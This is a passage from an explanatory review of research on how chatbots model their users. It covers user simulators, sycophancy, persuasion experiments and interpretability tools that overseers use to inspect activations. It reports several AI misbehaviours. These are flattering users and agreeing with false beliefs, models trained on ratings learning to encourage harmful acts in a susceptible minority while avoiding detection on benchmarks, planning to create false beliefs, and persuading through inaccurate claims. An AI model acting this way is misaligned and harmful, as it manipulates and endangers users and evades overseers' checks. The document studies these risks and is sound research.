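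As a control, Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the last quarter of the assistant's answer (at least 25 tokens), which a user would probably complain about. At temperature 0 on the maths problems, GLM-4.7's follow-up rate rose from 1.0% to 55.0%, with messages such as "Complete your answer", and the larger gpt-oss model's rose from 0.0% to 24.2%. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate stayed at zero, and the largest Qwen model's rose only from 0.8% to 4.9%. So GLM and gpt-oss can respond to what the assistant wrote, while Qwen's most probable user turn hardly depends on it.

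Some of the gpt-oss follow-ups may not be user reactions. One that the judge accepted starts with the marker gpt-oss uses for its own reasoning, then works through a chemistry problem that the assistant had left unfinished. That looks more like the assistant continuing its work in the user's turn. Cutting answers short would make this more common.

### Is the user's role a fair test?

Developers often train chat models only on the assistant's turns, so these models may not have practised writing as a user since pretraining. If most of their training conversations contained only one exchange, they may also have learned that a user turn begins a new problem. A chatbot could therefore anticipate its user's reaction while composing a reply and still repeat the user's question when made to write as the user.

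Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that their test measures what a model writes, not what it represents. They reply that if training never taught a model to continue as the user, it never instilled the ability they are looking for. This is fair as a description of the model's output, but it doesn't answer the objection that the ability could exist without showing up there.

Their results on real conversations support the objection. They removed the last user message from a set of health conversations and had Qwen3.5-2B write it. Of the messages it wrote, 36.7% were genuine follow-ups, compared with 0 to 2% on the maths, science and instruction-following questions. The same small model could react to an answer when the conversation resembled those in which people react to answers.

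Real users often don't react either. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT logs, consist of one message and one reply. Someone who has just received the right answer to a maths problem may leave. The largest Qwen model often wrote an empty or one-token user turn. The test counts this as a failure, but it may be a reasonable prediction.

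Training a model only on assistant turns can change the user turns it writes. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of multi-turn collaboration on maths problems, computing the loss only on the assistant's turns. The follow-up rate on the instruction-following and science questions rose from 1–2% to 46–48%, but accuracy on the school maths problems fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded replies leading to better conversations raised the follow-up rate only to 9–10% but preserved the model's maths skills.

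Imitating long conversations may have taught the model that conversations continue after an answer, which would make it better at the test without making it better at predicting people. Another interpretation is that learning to collaborate taught the model to anticipate its partner, but then we might expect the larger gain to come from reinforcement learning, where the reward depended on how the conversation went.

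### Simulators built for the purpose

Developers need simulated users to test and train chatbots cheaply, and usually get them by telling an assistant model to act as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model for the role. They took about 344,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted in general terms, and fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write the user's turns. The resulting model, UserLM-8B, also learned to produce a special token when the user would end the conversation.

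On real user messages from PRISM, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 14.9, compared with 40.3 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so UserLM-8B's loss was about one nat per token lower. UserLM-8B was also much better at detecting when a conversation was over.

One of Naous and colleagues' tests measured how often a simulated user slips into the assistant's role. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Assistant models playing the user tried to answer in roughly 20 to 60% of conversations, GPT-4o most often, while UserLM-8B did so in only 6%. These are old models, and the paper gives no figure for people, some of whom would surely guess. The difference between the simulators is therefore more informative than how close each rate is to zero.

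A model can predict words like a user's without having a state that produces them. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to train the state directly. Their model, HumanLM, is based on Qwen3-8B and learned to write short descriptions, such as "empathy towards victims", of a person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. During training, a second model compared these descriptions with what the person wrote and rewarded those that fitted. Before replying as the person, HumanLM writes out its reasoning about these states.

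This is close to the first section's definition of a simulation, because HumanLM reads a message, writes down the reader's state and produces a reply from it. But it estimates that state afresh from the whole context each time instead of updating an earlier estimate. The benefit also varied. Averaged over six kinds of text, including book reviews and political comments, HumanLM scored 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with what people actually wrote, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model. On conversations with chatbots, it scored 6.1, compared with 5.8 for a model trained with rewards for its replies alone. Wu and colleagues had no profiles of the users in those conversations, so HumanLM had little to base a personal state on.

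*COGENT* goes further by dividing the simulated person into separate components run by GPT-5.4. One component updates states such as frustration after each event, and another uses them to decide whether to continue, ask for help or give up. In a demonstration, a simulated user with low initial frustration tried again to open an unavailable report, while one with high frustration asked for help after a single attempt. COGENT matched 59.8% of people's recorded actions on a computer, while GPT-5.4 matched 53.7% when simply told to act as a user. Engineers had to supply this structure, and it improved the predictions only modestly.

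Kang and colleagues propose tandem models, which take almost the opposite approach. A model that has only been pretrained writes several possible user messages, and a chat model picks the one that fits best, without rewriting it. The pretrained model still draws on the mixture of speakers it learned from human text, and the chat model is better at keeping the conversation on track.

Chat models put too many preferences into the messages they write as the user. Across model families, they included three to seven times as many per message as people or pretrained models did. In a travel-planning example, when the assistant asked how the user was doing, a person and the pretrained model both replied that they were fine, but the chat model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating.

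Naous and colleagues' figures don't entirely agree with this. On the user messages in PRISM, the pretrained Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 90, more than twice that of its assistant version. The two groups may have formatted the conversations differently, and pretrained models are sensitive to formatting.

### The direction behind assistant bias

Simulated users tend to be cooperative, long-winded and determined to finish the task. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* looks for the source of this bias in the activations of Qwen3.5-9B. The model read 720 real conversations and reflected on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The "user role vector" is the average activation for the user reflections minus the average for the assistant reflections. Because each pair of reflections concerns the same conversation, the topic should largely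 cancel out.

Adding this vector while the model wrote a request made the request shorter, more casual and less densely informative. The request's score for resembling a real user's message rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed slightly away from most of the 20 traits typical of assistants, such as cooperativeness.

Becoming more like users in general didn't make the model better at predicting particular users. In one test, the model followed 735 real conversations, each eight turns long, and predicted after every reply whether the user would leave. With strong steering, it predicted that the user would leave in 67% of conversations, up from 48% without steering. But it picked the right turn in only 4.4% of conversations, the same as without steering. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right turn in 10.7% and GPT-5.4 in 3.9%,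 while picking one of the eight turns at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

The same thing happened when the model played a student struggling with maths. Strong steering made it express doubt in 57% of its messages, compared with 34% for real students, and weakened the individual traits that researchers had described in the prompt. The vector therefore seems to encode a general user character, which is more like a summary than a simulation of one person. The vector does help explain assistant bias, since the model's activations drifted away from the user's side as conversations went on.

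### Simulated users beside real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with a chatbot, then had 31 simulated users do the same. They built an index out of 100 by averaging six scores: four for behaviour, one for how often the chatbot succeeded and one for how users rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

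For each behaviour, the score compares its rate *M* among simulated users with its rate *H* among people:

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. A simulator that was polite in exactly 15.3% of its turns would score 100, even if it was polite at the wrong moments. The index can therefore identify a bad simulation, but a high score doesn't mean the simulator can predict how any one person will react.

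Simulated users also made the chatbot's tasks easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, which volunteered information early and rarely expressed anger. UserLM-8B and HumanLM instead made the tasks harder, and scored only 62.0 and 46.9 on the index. Zhou and colleagues think these small models had trouble following the instructions for the role. The task was also very different from HumanLM's training data, since this version was trained on opinions from Reddit.

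Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 57.4% of coding and maths tasks when UserLM-8B played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. They concluded that realistic users are harder to help. But UserLM-8B also added demands that weren't part of the task, so some of the difficulty may have come from the simulator's errors rather than its realism.

Simulated users match some real users better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot's success with simulated users and with people on 18 retail tasks. The success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the tasks where the chatbot had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Part of this higher success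 rate is probably an artefact, because the researchers selected those tasks based on failures in just five simulated runs.

More recent models come closer to people's average behaviour. *MIMESIS* (2026) applied Zhou and colleagues' four behaviour scores to 128 real users from PRISM. The averages were 79.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 69.0 for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.1 for a 9-billion-parameter model trained as a simulator. All three general models did worst on communication style.

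Capable models have particular trouble imitating people with less knowledge. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a real user complains that the colours in a program aren't updating properly. The simulated user identifies the programming mistake and tells the assistant which calls to fix. Across all the conversations, this simulator put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. Someone who can't find the bug reacts to a technical explanation differently from someone who can, so a simulation has to match what the user knows. Kang and colleagues suggest having a second model estimate how likely the person is to know something and reject messages that assume too much knowledge.

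### Predicting one person's reaction

Jin and colleagues come closest to testing the update rule and the output rule on real people. While chatting with one of 20 models, 1,058 participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer these reactions. A judge gave their guesses an average score of 2.54, where 2 means minimal overlap with the real reaction and 3 means partial overlap. The models usually saw the user's next message as well, so the task was easier than forecasting.

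The models also tried to predict the participant's next message. They scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning when they had only the conversation, and 30.6 when they also had the participant's private thoughts. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 21.3 to 35.5. In the notation of the first section, the thoughts supply part of the user's true state *z*′. The improvement shows that the models had been missing some of that state, but even with more of it they still predicted the message poorly.

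A score near 100 is unrealistic, because the same person could sensibly say many different things next. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how well a friend, or the participants themselves a day later, could have predicted the messages. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the shortfall is due to the models. Still, a chatbot that chose its words by predicting how a particular user would react would often predict poorly.

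Better training may improve the forecasts more than greater general ability does. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a small model when a judge, shown a person's history, found its reply hard to tell from the real one. The trained model produced more convincing replies than GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which did little better than an ordinary Qwen3-8B. Kang and colleagues warn that such judges can favour a model that always gives the most typically human reply. Because real people vary, a simulator could score well with these judges while missing most of what people say.

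### Writing the reaction down first

A model that reasons before answering could predict how the user might react to a draft and use that prediction in its final reply. So far, reasoning alone has done little to improve simulated users. Telling the untrained Qwen3-8B to think first lowered its average score in Wu and colleagues' tests from 9.5 to 8.4. For the simulated maths student, step-by-step reasoning changed the similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.57 out of 5, but adding a profile of the student to the reasoning prompt raised it to 3.43. Kang and colleagues found that, of the models they compared, a Qwen3 reasoning model departed most from the order in which people make requests and give information.

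Accurate thoughts do help, as the participants' private notes showed. HumanLM's gains also came from training the content of its reasoning. When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the final reply, models scored almost the same with reasoning (10.4) as without it (10.3), probably because an untrained model fills its reasoning with generic guesses about the person. The strongest models may be an exception, since Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning greatly improved a weaker model's answers in Yadav and colleagues' forecasting test.

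Researchers can also generate such thoughts from a known reply. *Recon* (2026) gives a model the context and the person's real reply, and asks it to write the inner monologue that led to the reply, as if the reply didn't exist yet. These monologues may make good training data, but they aren't evidence that the model could have predicted the reply, because it had already seen it.

By the first section's test, a written prediction counts as simulation if editing it changes the reply. The prediction should also change when the draft or the user changes. A model that writes "the user may feel defensive" before every correction is only repeating an association.

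Researchers could, for instance, edit the model's prediction so that the quizmaster laughs at a blunt correction instead of objecting to it, and see whether the correction becomes blunter. They could also make the model reply before it writes the prediction. If that reply were just as gentle as the final one, the written prediction probably made no difference. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses this kind of interruption on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, forcing early answers to multiple-choice questions to compare the answer a model would already give with what it goes on to write.

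Even then, the network might have predicted the reaction in its activations without writing it down. Zhong and colleagues found that a user's identity could affect a model's answers even though its written reasoning almost never mentioned the user. Experiments on the text can therefore show that a model uses a written simulation, but they can't rule out an unwritten one.

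## What does each answer imply for manipulation?

A chatbot can manipulate people, meaning influence them by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, without being able to simulate them. A summary of the user is enough for some methods. The chatbot can agree with a user's opinion if it has an estimate of that opinion, and it can treat gullible users differently from others if it can classify users as gullible or not. But leading someone through planned steps to a belief they would have rejected at the start requires a simulation, because the chatbot needs a forward model, which predicts how each message will change what the person thinks.

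### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Agreeing with a user isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the user may be right. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion, and counts only the changes the opinion causes.

According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), adding a sentence like "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Because the user has stated the belief, the network can copy it from the text and needs almost no user model.

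Flattery can also work without any knowledge of the individual. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's members had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases on average. Most people like to hear that they were right, so a model can give this answer to everyone.

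Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to a less agreeable one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

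A model's estimate of the user matters more when the user hasn't stated an opinion. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave the conversations to two models and asked them to explain political topics. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how well the explanations reflected their views. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the models had inferred a student's politics accurately. We would expect this if a single estimate, of the user's political views, shaped the explanation.

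For personal advice, the results depended on the model. When given a short profile of the user, like those chatbots keep in memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to side with the user and Claude Sonnet 4 became 33% more likely. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the prompt rather than from knowing about the user.

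These measurements don't all capture the same behaviour. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on one benchmark, which mostly counts agreement on facts, and as the least on another, which measures flattery of the user's self-image. A developer could therefore train a model to stop agreeing with false claims and still leave it telling users that they behaved well.

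### Singling out susceptible users

The clearest example of targeting comes from an experiment on a small model that is now old. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most of them rated sound advice highly, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Background descriptions implied that users in the minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, two users with nearly identical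 stories but different character traits got opposite responses.

These conversations were one turn long. The model read a message, replied and received a rating, so it never had to plan a second step. It could maximise its ratings with a rule like this:

reply = encouragement if *s* = "susceptible", sound advice otherwise.

Here *s* is a one-bit summary. The network doesn't need to forecast how a user will react, because training tried both replies on each kind of user and reinforced the one that got the better rating. A model that only summarises its users can therefore do serious harm. If a chatbot with 100 million users behaved this way towards 2% of them, it would encourage two million people to hurt themselves or others.

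If susceptible users are rare, a model needs strong evidence to identify them. Suppose that encouragement gets a thumbs-up from susceptible users and a thumbs-down from everyone else, and that sound advice does the reverse. Encouragement is then more likely than sound advice to get a thumbs-up only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the evidence must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A description of someone as gullible could easily be that strong, but real users rarely describe themselves that way. Weaker cues can together be strong enough, though. For example, three independent cues that are each four times as common among susceptible users as among others are together 64 times as common (4 × 4 × 4).

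Williams and colleagues report that the targeting still emerged when the descriptions didn't say that users were gullible. But they had no real users, and probes trained on explicit statements of a trait have worked poorly on natural conversations. The experiment shows that ratings can teach a model to target people if the text contains enough to identify them, but not how often real conversations do.

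It also doesn't show what training on longer conversations would produce. When Williams and colleagues optimised for ratings over up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so a better method might still teach a model to plan.

Targeting of this kind hardly affects a model's average behaviour. In a test on 500 randomly chosen users, about ten would be susceptible, and even if the model gave all ten harmful replies, the overall rate of such replies would rise by only two percentage points. A test without any susceptible users would not detect the targeting. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training.

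On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. As Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. This supports the concern about training on user ratings, but it isn't evidence of targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not different treatment of a susceptible group.

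### Planning how to change someone's mind

Some deceptions require more than a fixed reaction to the victim. *Language Models Model Us*, an essay on how much models infer about writers, gives the example of a con artist who has to keep a victim's trust for a long time. A single claim that the victim doesn't believe may end the deception, so the con artist needs to know in advance what the victim will believe.

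In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) turned a simple version of this problem into a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, how fast they develop and how much the public trusts them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

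Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, the target prefers C, and the target dislikes fast development. The persuader can't lie, so to win it has to reveal that A would slow development and that C would speed it up. It also has to withhold the facts that B would slow development and increase public trust, which the target likes, because the target would choose B if it knew them.

A persuader that reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, wins with probability

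(7/9)ⁿ [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both useful ones then come up. The result is highest at *n* = 6, where it is only 7.5%.

The target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. The persuader could see the target's values and knowledge in "revealed" games, but had to ask about them in "hidden" games. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, compared with 22% for people. In the hidden games, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than a 10% baseline.

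A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the stronger model o3 and added human targets. Some of these people played a role with assigned values, and others used their own.

| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
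| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

In the revealed games, the persuader is given the target's state (*z* in the first section) but still has to work out how different facts would change the target's choice. That calculation is a small forward model of a target whose reactions follow from simple addition, and o3 did it much better than people. In the hidden games, the persuader first has to find out *z*. Against the program, o3 asked fewer questions per game than people (4.7 compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5).

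Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive strategies. They acknowledge other explanations, including weak multi-step planning and the program's unnatural refusal to volunteer information. The revealed games suggest that o3 was worse at finding out the target's state than at predicting its effects.

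This disadvantage largely disappeared when the targets were human. With role-playing targets, o3 won 51% of the hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. The same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games, so o3 must have succeeded mostly by other means. Some people volunteered what they cared about, and others may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. People using their own values could also change their minds about what mattered.

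Not all of this was manipulation. The role-players almost never chose a worse option than the program would, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. The samples were also small, with o3's 94% coming from only 18 games. Still, the experiments show that a chatbot can change people's choices without the careful questioning that the hidden games were designed to require.

### Arranging what others believe

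*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested planning without persuasive talk. In its test, NCP-ExploreToM, a model is told which beliefs characters should end up with. It then moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms to produce those beliefs. To make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, the model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks concern what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combine up to three goals.

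The researchers gave 600 of these tasks to six models and collected one human attempt at each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the human participants. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded on 350, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 209 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 148. These models all date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model read a finished story and only had to say what the characters believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 355 of the 440 false-belief items in this version, far more than when it had to cause the beliefs itself. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions. On these tasks, GPT-5 therefore showed little of the gap that Riemer and colleagues found in older models between predicting someone's mind and acting on the prediction.

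This is better evidence of a forward model than a false-belief question is, because the language model has to compare actions by the beliefs they would produce. But the characters believe what they see, go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious. The task therefore requires a rule for how people update their beliefs from what they notice, but not for how they react to an argument or to someone they distrust.

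People and models both produced true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign because it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. However, producing a false belief usually means hiding something as well as showing something, so the difference may come from that extra step and not from reluctance to deceive. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models, which makes the result less reassuring.

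### Does personal information make persuasion more effective?

If user models were important for persuasion, a chatbot should be more persuasive when it is told about the person it is talking to. Two large experiments appear to give conflicting results on this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

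When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, debating it raised their odds of agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with debating a person who had no such information. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which wasn't statistically significant. Dividing the first result by the second (1.812 / 1.219) gives the effect of the information itself, an increase of about 49% in the odds. The original paper reported this effect as significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) identifies a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (*P* = 0.07). The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people without it, but not that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

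Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of personal information much more precisely. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, in the model's instructions.
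- They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with participants' opinions, demographics and politics.
- They used the same information to train a second model, which chose the most persuasive reply from several drafts.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method ever added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

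The corrected results of the two studies don't contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with each type of opponent, so their results are compatible with a large benefit from personal information or with none. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a small benefit, and found one.

The studies' different designs could also produce a real difference in results. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so it had to be selective, and knowing the opponent might help it choose arguments. The models in the British study could fill a conversation with facts, more than 25 in some conditions. The British participants were also discussing their own views, usually for several turns, so even a model without personal information could learn about them from their messages. The debaters argued for a side the researchers had assigned,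 so their messages revealed less about their beliefs. The British experiments therefore measured the benefit of extra information about the user, not the benefit of having a user model at all.

The small effect of personalisation may also reflect how poorly current models use the information. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that a personalised approach has strictly more options than a general one, so the useful question is which kind of personalisation works best. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) similarly said that their earlier study had found no benefit from demographic targeting, but that result might be a lower bound. In MindGames with people's own values, o3 won 94% of games when it saw the targets' survey answers and 43% when it didn't, but the difference was not significant when the researchers excluded fewer games.

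Hackenburg and colleagues also built something close to a forward model. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, given the conversation so far, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 drafts. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. With this help, the small Llama-3.1-8B was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The chosen replies also contained more factual claims, so the predictor may have learned that facts persuade people in general, not how each person would react.

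Persuading people with information isn't necessarily honest. When the researchers prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A chatbot can therefore mislead many people by making a lot of dubious claims, even if it has almost no information about any of those people.

### What a forward model would add

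A chatbot that works from a summary is mostly limited to methods that its training rewarded or that it learned from text. With a good forward model, it could plan for a person unlike anyone in its training data and reject messages that would make that person suspicious, without trying them first. This would matter most with people who check claims and ask questions, and in deceptions that last for weeks. The persuasion experiments mostly measured the effect of a single short conversation, so they provide little evidence about either case.

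Long plans also need accurate predictions. Suppose a plan has five steps and the model has an 80% chance of correctly predicting the person's reaction to each one. All five predictions will be right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The model can revise its plan after each reply, but a bad mistake may already have made the person distrust it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, models were still poor at predicting real users' next messages, so flattery, targeting and misleading facts are probably the more immediate dangers.

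Gradual influence may not need a forward model either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems learning what individuals want could slowly shift those wants in commercially or politically valuable directions. A chatbot could plan such a shift, but training could also produce it by rewarding each small push.

Honest help can benefit from the same abilities. *Language Models Model Us* gives the example of explaining gravity differently to an eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate, which requires only a summary of the user. A forward model could help a tutor choose between explanations for a specific student. In the quiz example, it could predict that the quizmaster will reject a correction given without explanation but accept one that explains how narrow the Great Wall is.

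A tutor needs such predictions less than a manipulator does, because it can ask students what confuses them, and they usually want it to know. It can also check whether an explanation worked by setting another problem. A manipulator can't openly ask whether its victim is becoming suspicious. Forecasting would help a tutor most when students can't describe their own mistake. A student who believes heavy objects always fall faster may not think to mention it. A tutor that could predict this student's answer about two metal balls of different weights could have the student drop them together and see both land at the same time.

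## What does each answer imply for oversight?

An overseer may want to know whether a chatbot has classified a user as gullible, or chooses its words by predicting how that user will react. They can look for both in the activations, but the right tool depends on the form of the user model. The overseer also reads and grades the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot may have learned something about the overseer too.

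### Choosing a tool

If a model summarises its user as a set of stable traits, linear probes are well suited to reading that summary. They take little enough compute for a developer to run them on every token of every conversation. But the developer has to choose the trait in advance, so a probe for age won't reveal that the model has classified someone as gullible.

If the network rebuilds a user's belief only when needed, an overseer has to probe for it at the right moment. In Kamdar's experiment with Qwen3-8B, the probes worked at the end of the message that brought the disputed claim back up, and the signal depended on access to the user's original words. If an overseer probes the quizmaster's conversation during a digression about snacks, the probe may find no belief about the Great Wall, although the network will rebuild one as soon as the quiz resumes. The overseer could instead add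 a question about what the user believes, but the question itself may prompt the inference.

A simulation is harder to inspect than a summary because a person can react to a message in many ways. To find the prediction "will laugh, then check the old schoolbook" with a probe, researchers would have to think of that reaction first and collect examples of it. With a decoder that answers in ordinary language, they don't need to list the possible reactions in advance. Transluce's decoder for revealed beliefs works this way, but it might infer a trait itself instead of reading it from the activations. Two newer methods are meant to make such mistakes easier to catch.

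### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the job between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations *a* of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at one layer and compares them with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. At each token, it keeps the 16 strongest and discards the rest:

*a*′ = **W**₂ TopK(**W**₁*a* + **b**).

Here **W**₁ and **b** score the concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and **W**₂ turns the result back into a vector. The decoder is an adapted copy of Llama. It receives *a*′ and a question, such as whether the assistant is assuming a particular gender for the user, and writes an answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to support a particular answer.

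Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. Llama read a passage, the encoder compressed the activations from 16 of the passage's tokens, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens. They then trained only the decoder on questions about 78 of the 80 user traits in Transluce's earlier data, and tested it on the other two, gender and age. With enough web text, it did about as well as a decoder that received the whole residual stream. A few concepts per token therefore carried most of the information about these traits that a decoder could use.

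An overseer can check an answer by looking up which concepts were active. Another language model has labelled each concept by describing the passages that activate it most. These labels can be hard to interpret. In one example, Llama had been told that the user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts in the user's message were labelled as being about the names Jeff and Luis. Those names fit a male user, but an overseer wouldn't expect to find the assumption that the user is male under those labels.

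The check is also weaker than it first appears. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, but its label also covers full stops, so it might be active on many harmless messages too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily test which concern caused the refusals.

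There was better evidence for the decoder's explanation of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes reported that Llama was considering dates. Date concepts were active in more than 90% of these cases, and earlier research had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates. The equivalent check for a user trait would be to suppress its concept and see whether the chatbot's advice changes.

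The decoder's answers also depend on how the overseer words the question. In tests on disguised harmful requests, Huang and colleagues reported each method's result with the best of three wordings. For one type of disguise, the decoder recognised what Llama was about to do more than three times as often when they removed the restriction to a few concepts, so the encoder had evidently discarded information that mattered. The encoder's concepts also stopped becoming much easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training.

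### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, drop the question altogether. Their method uses two further copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser *V*, receives a single activation vector *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor *R*, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

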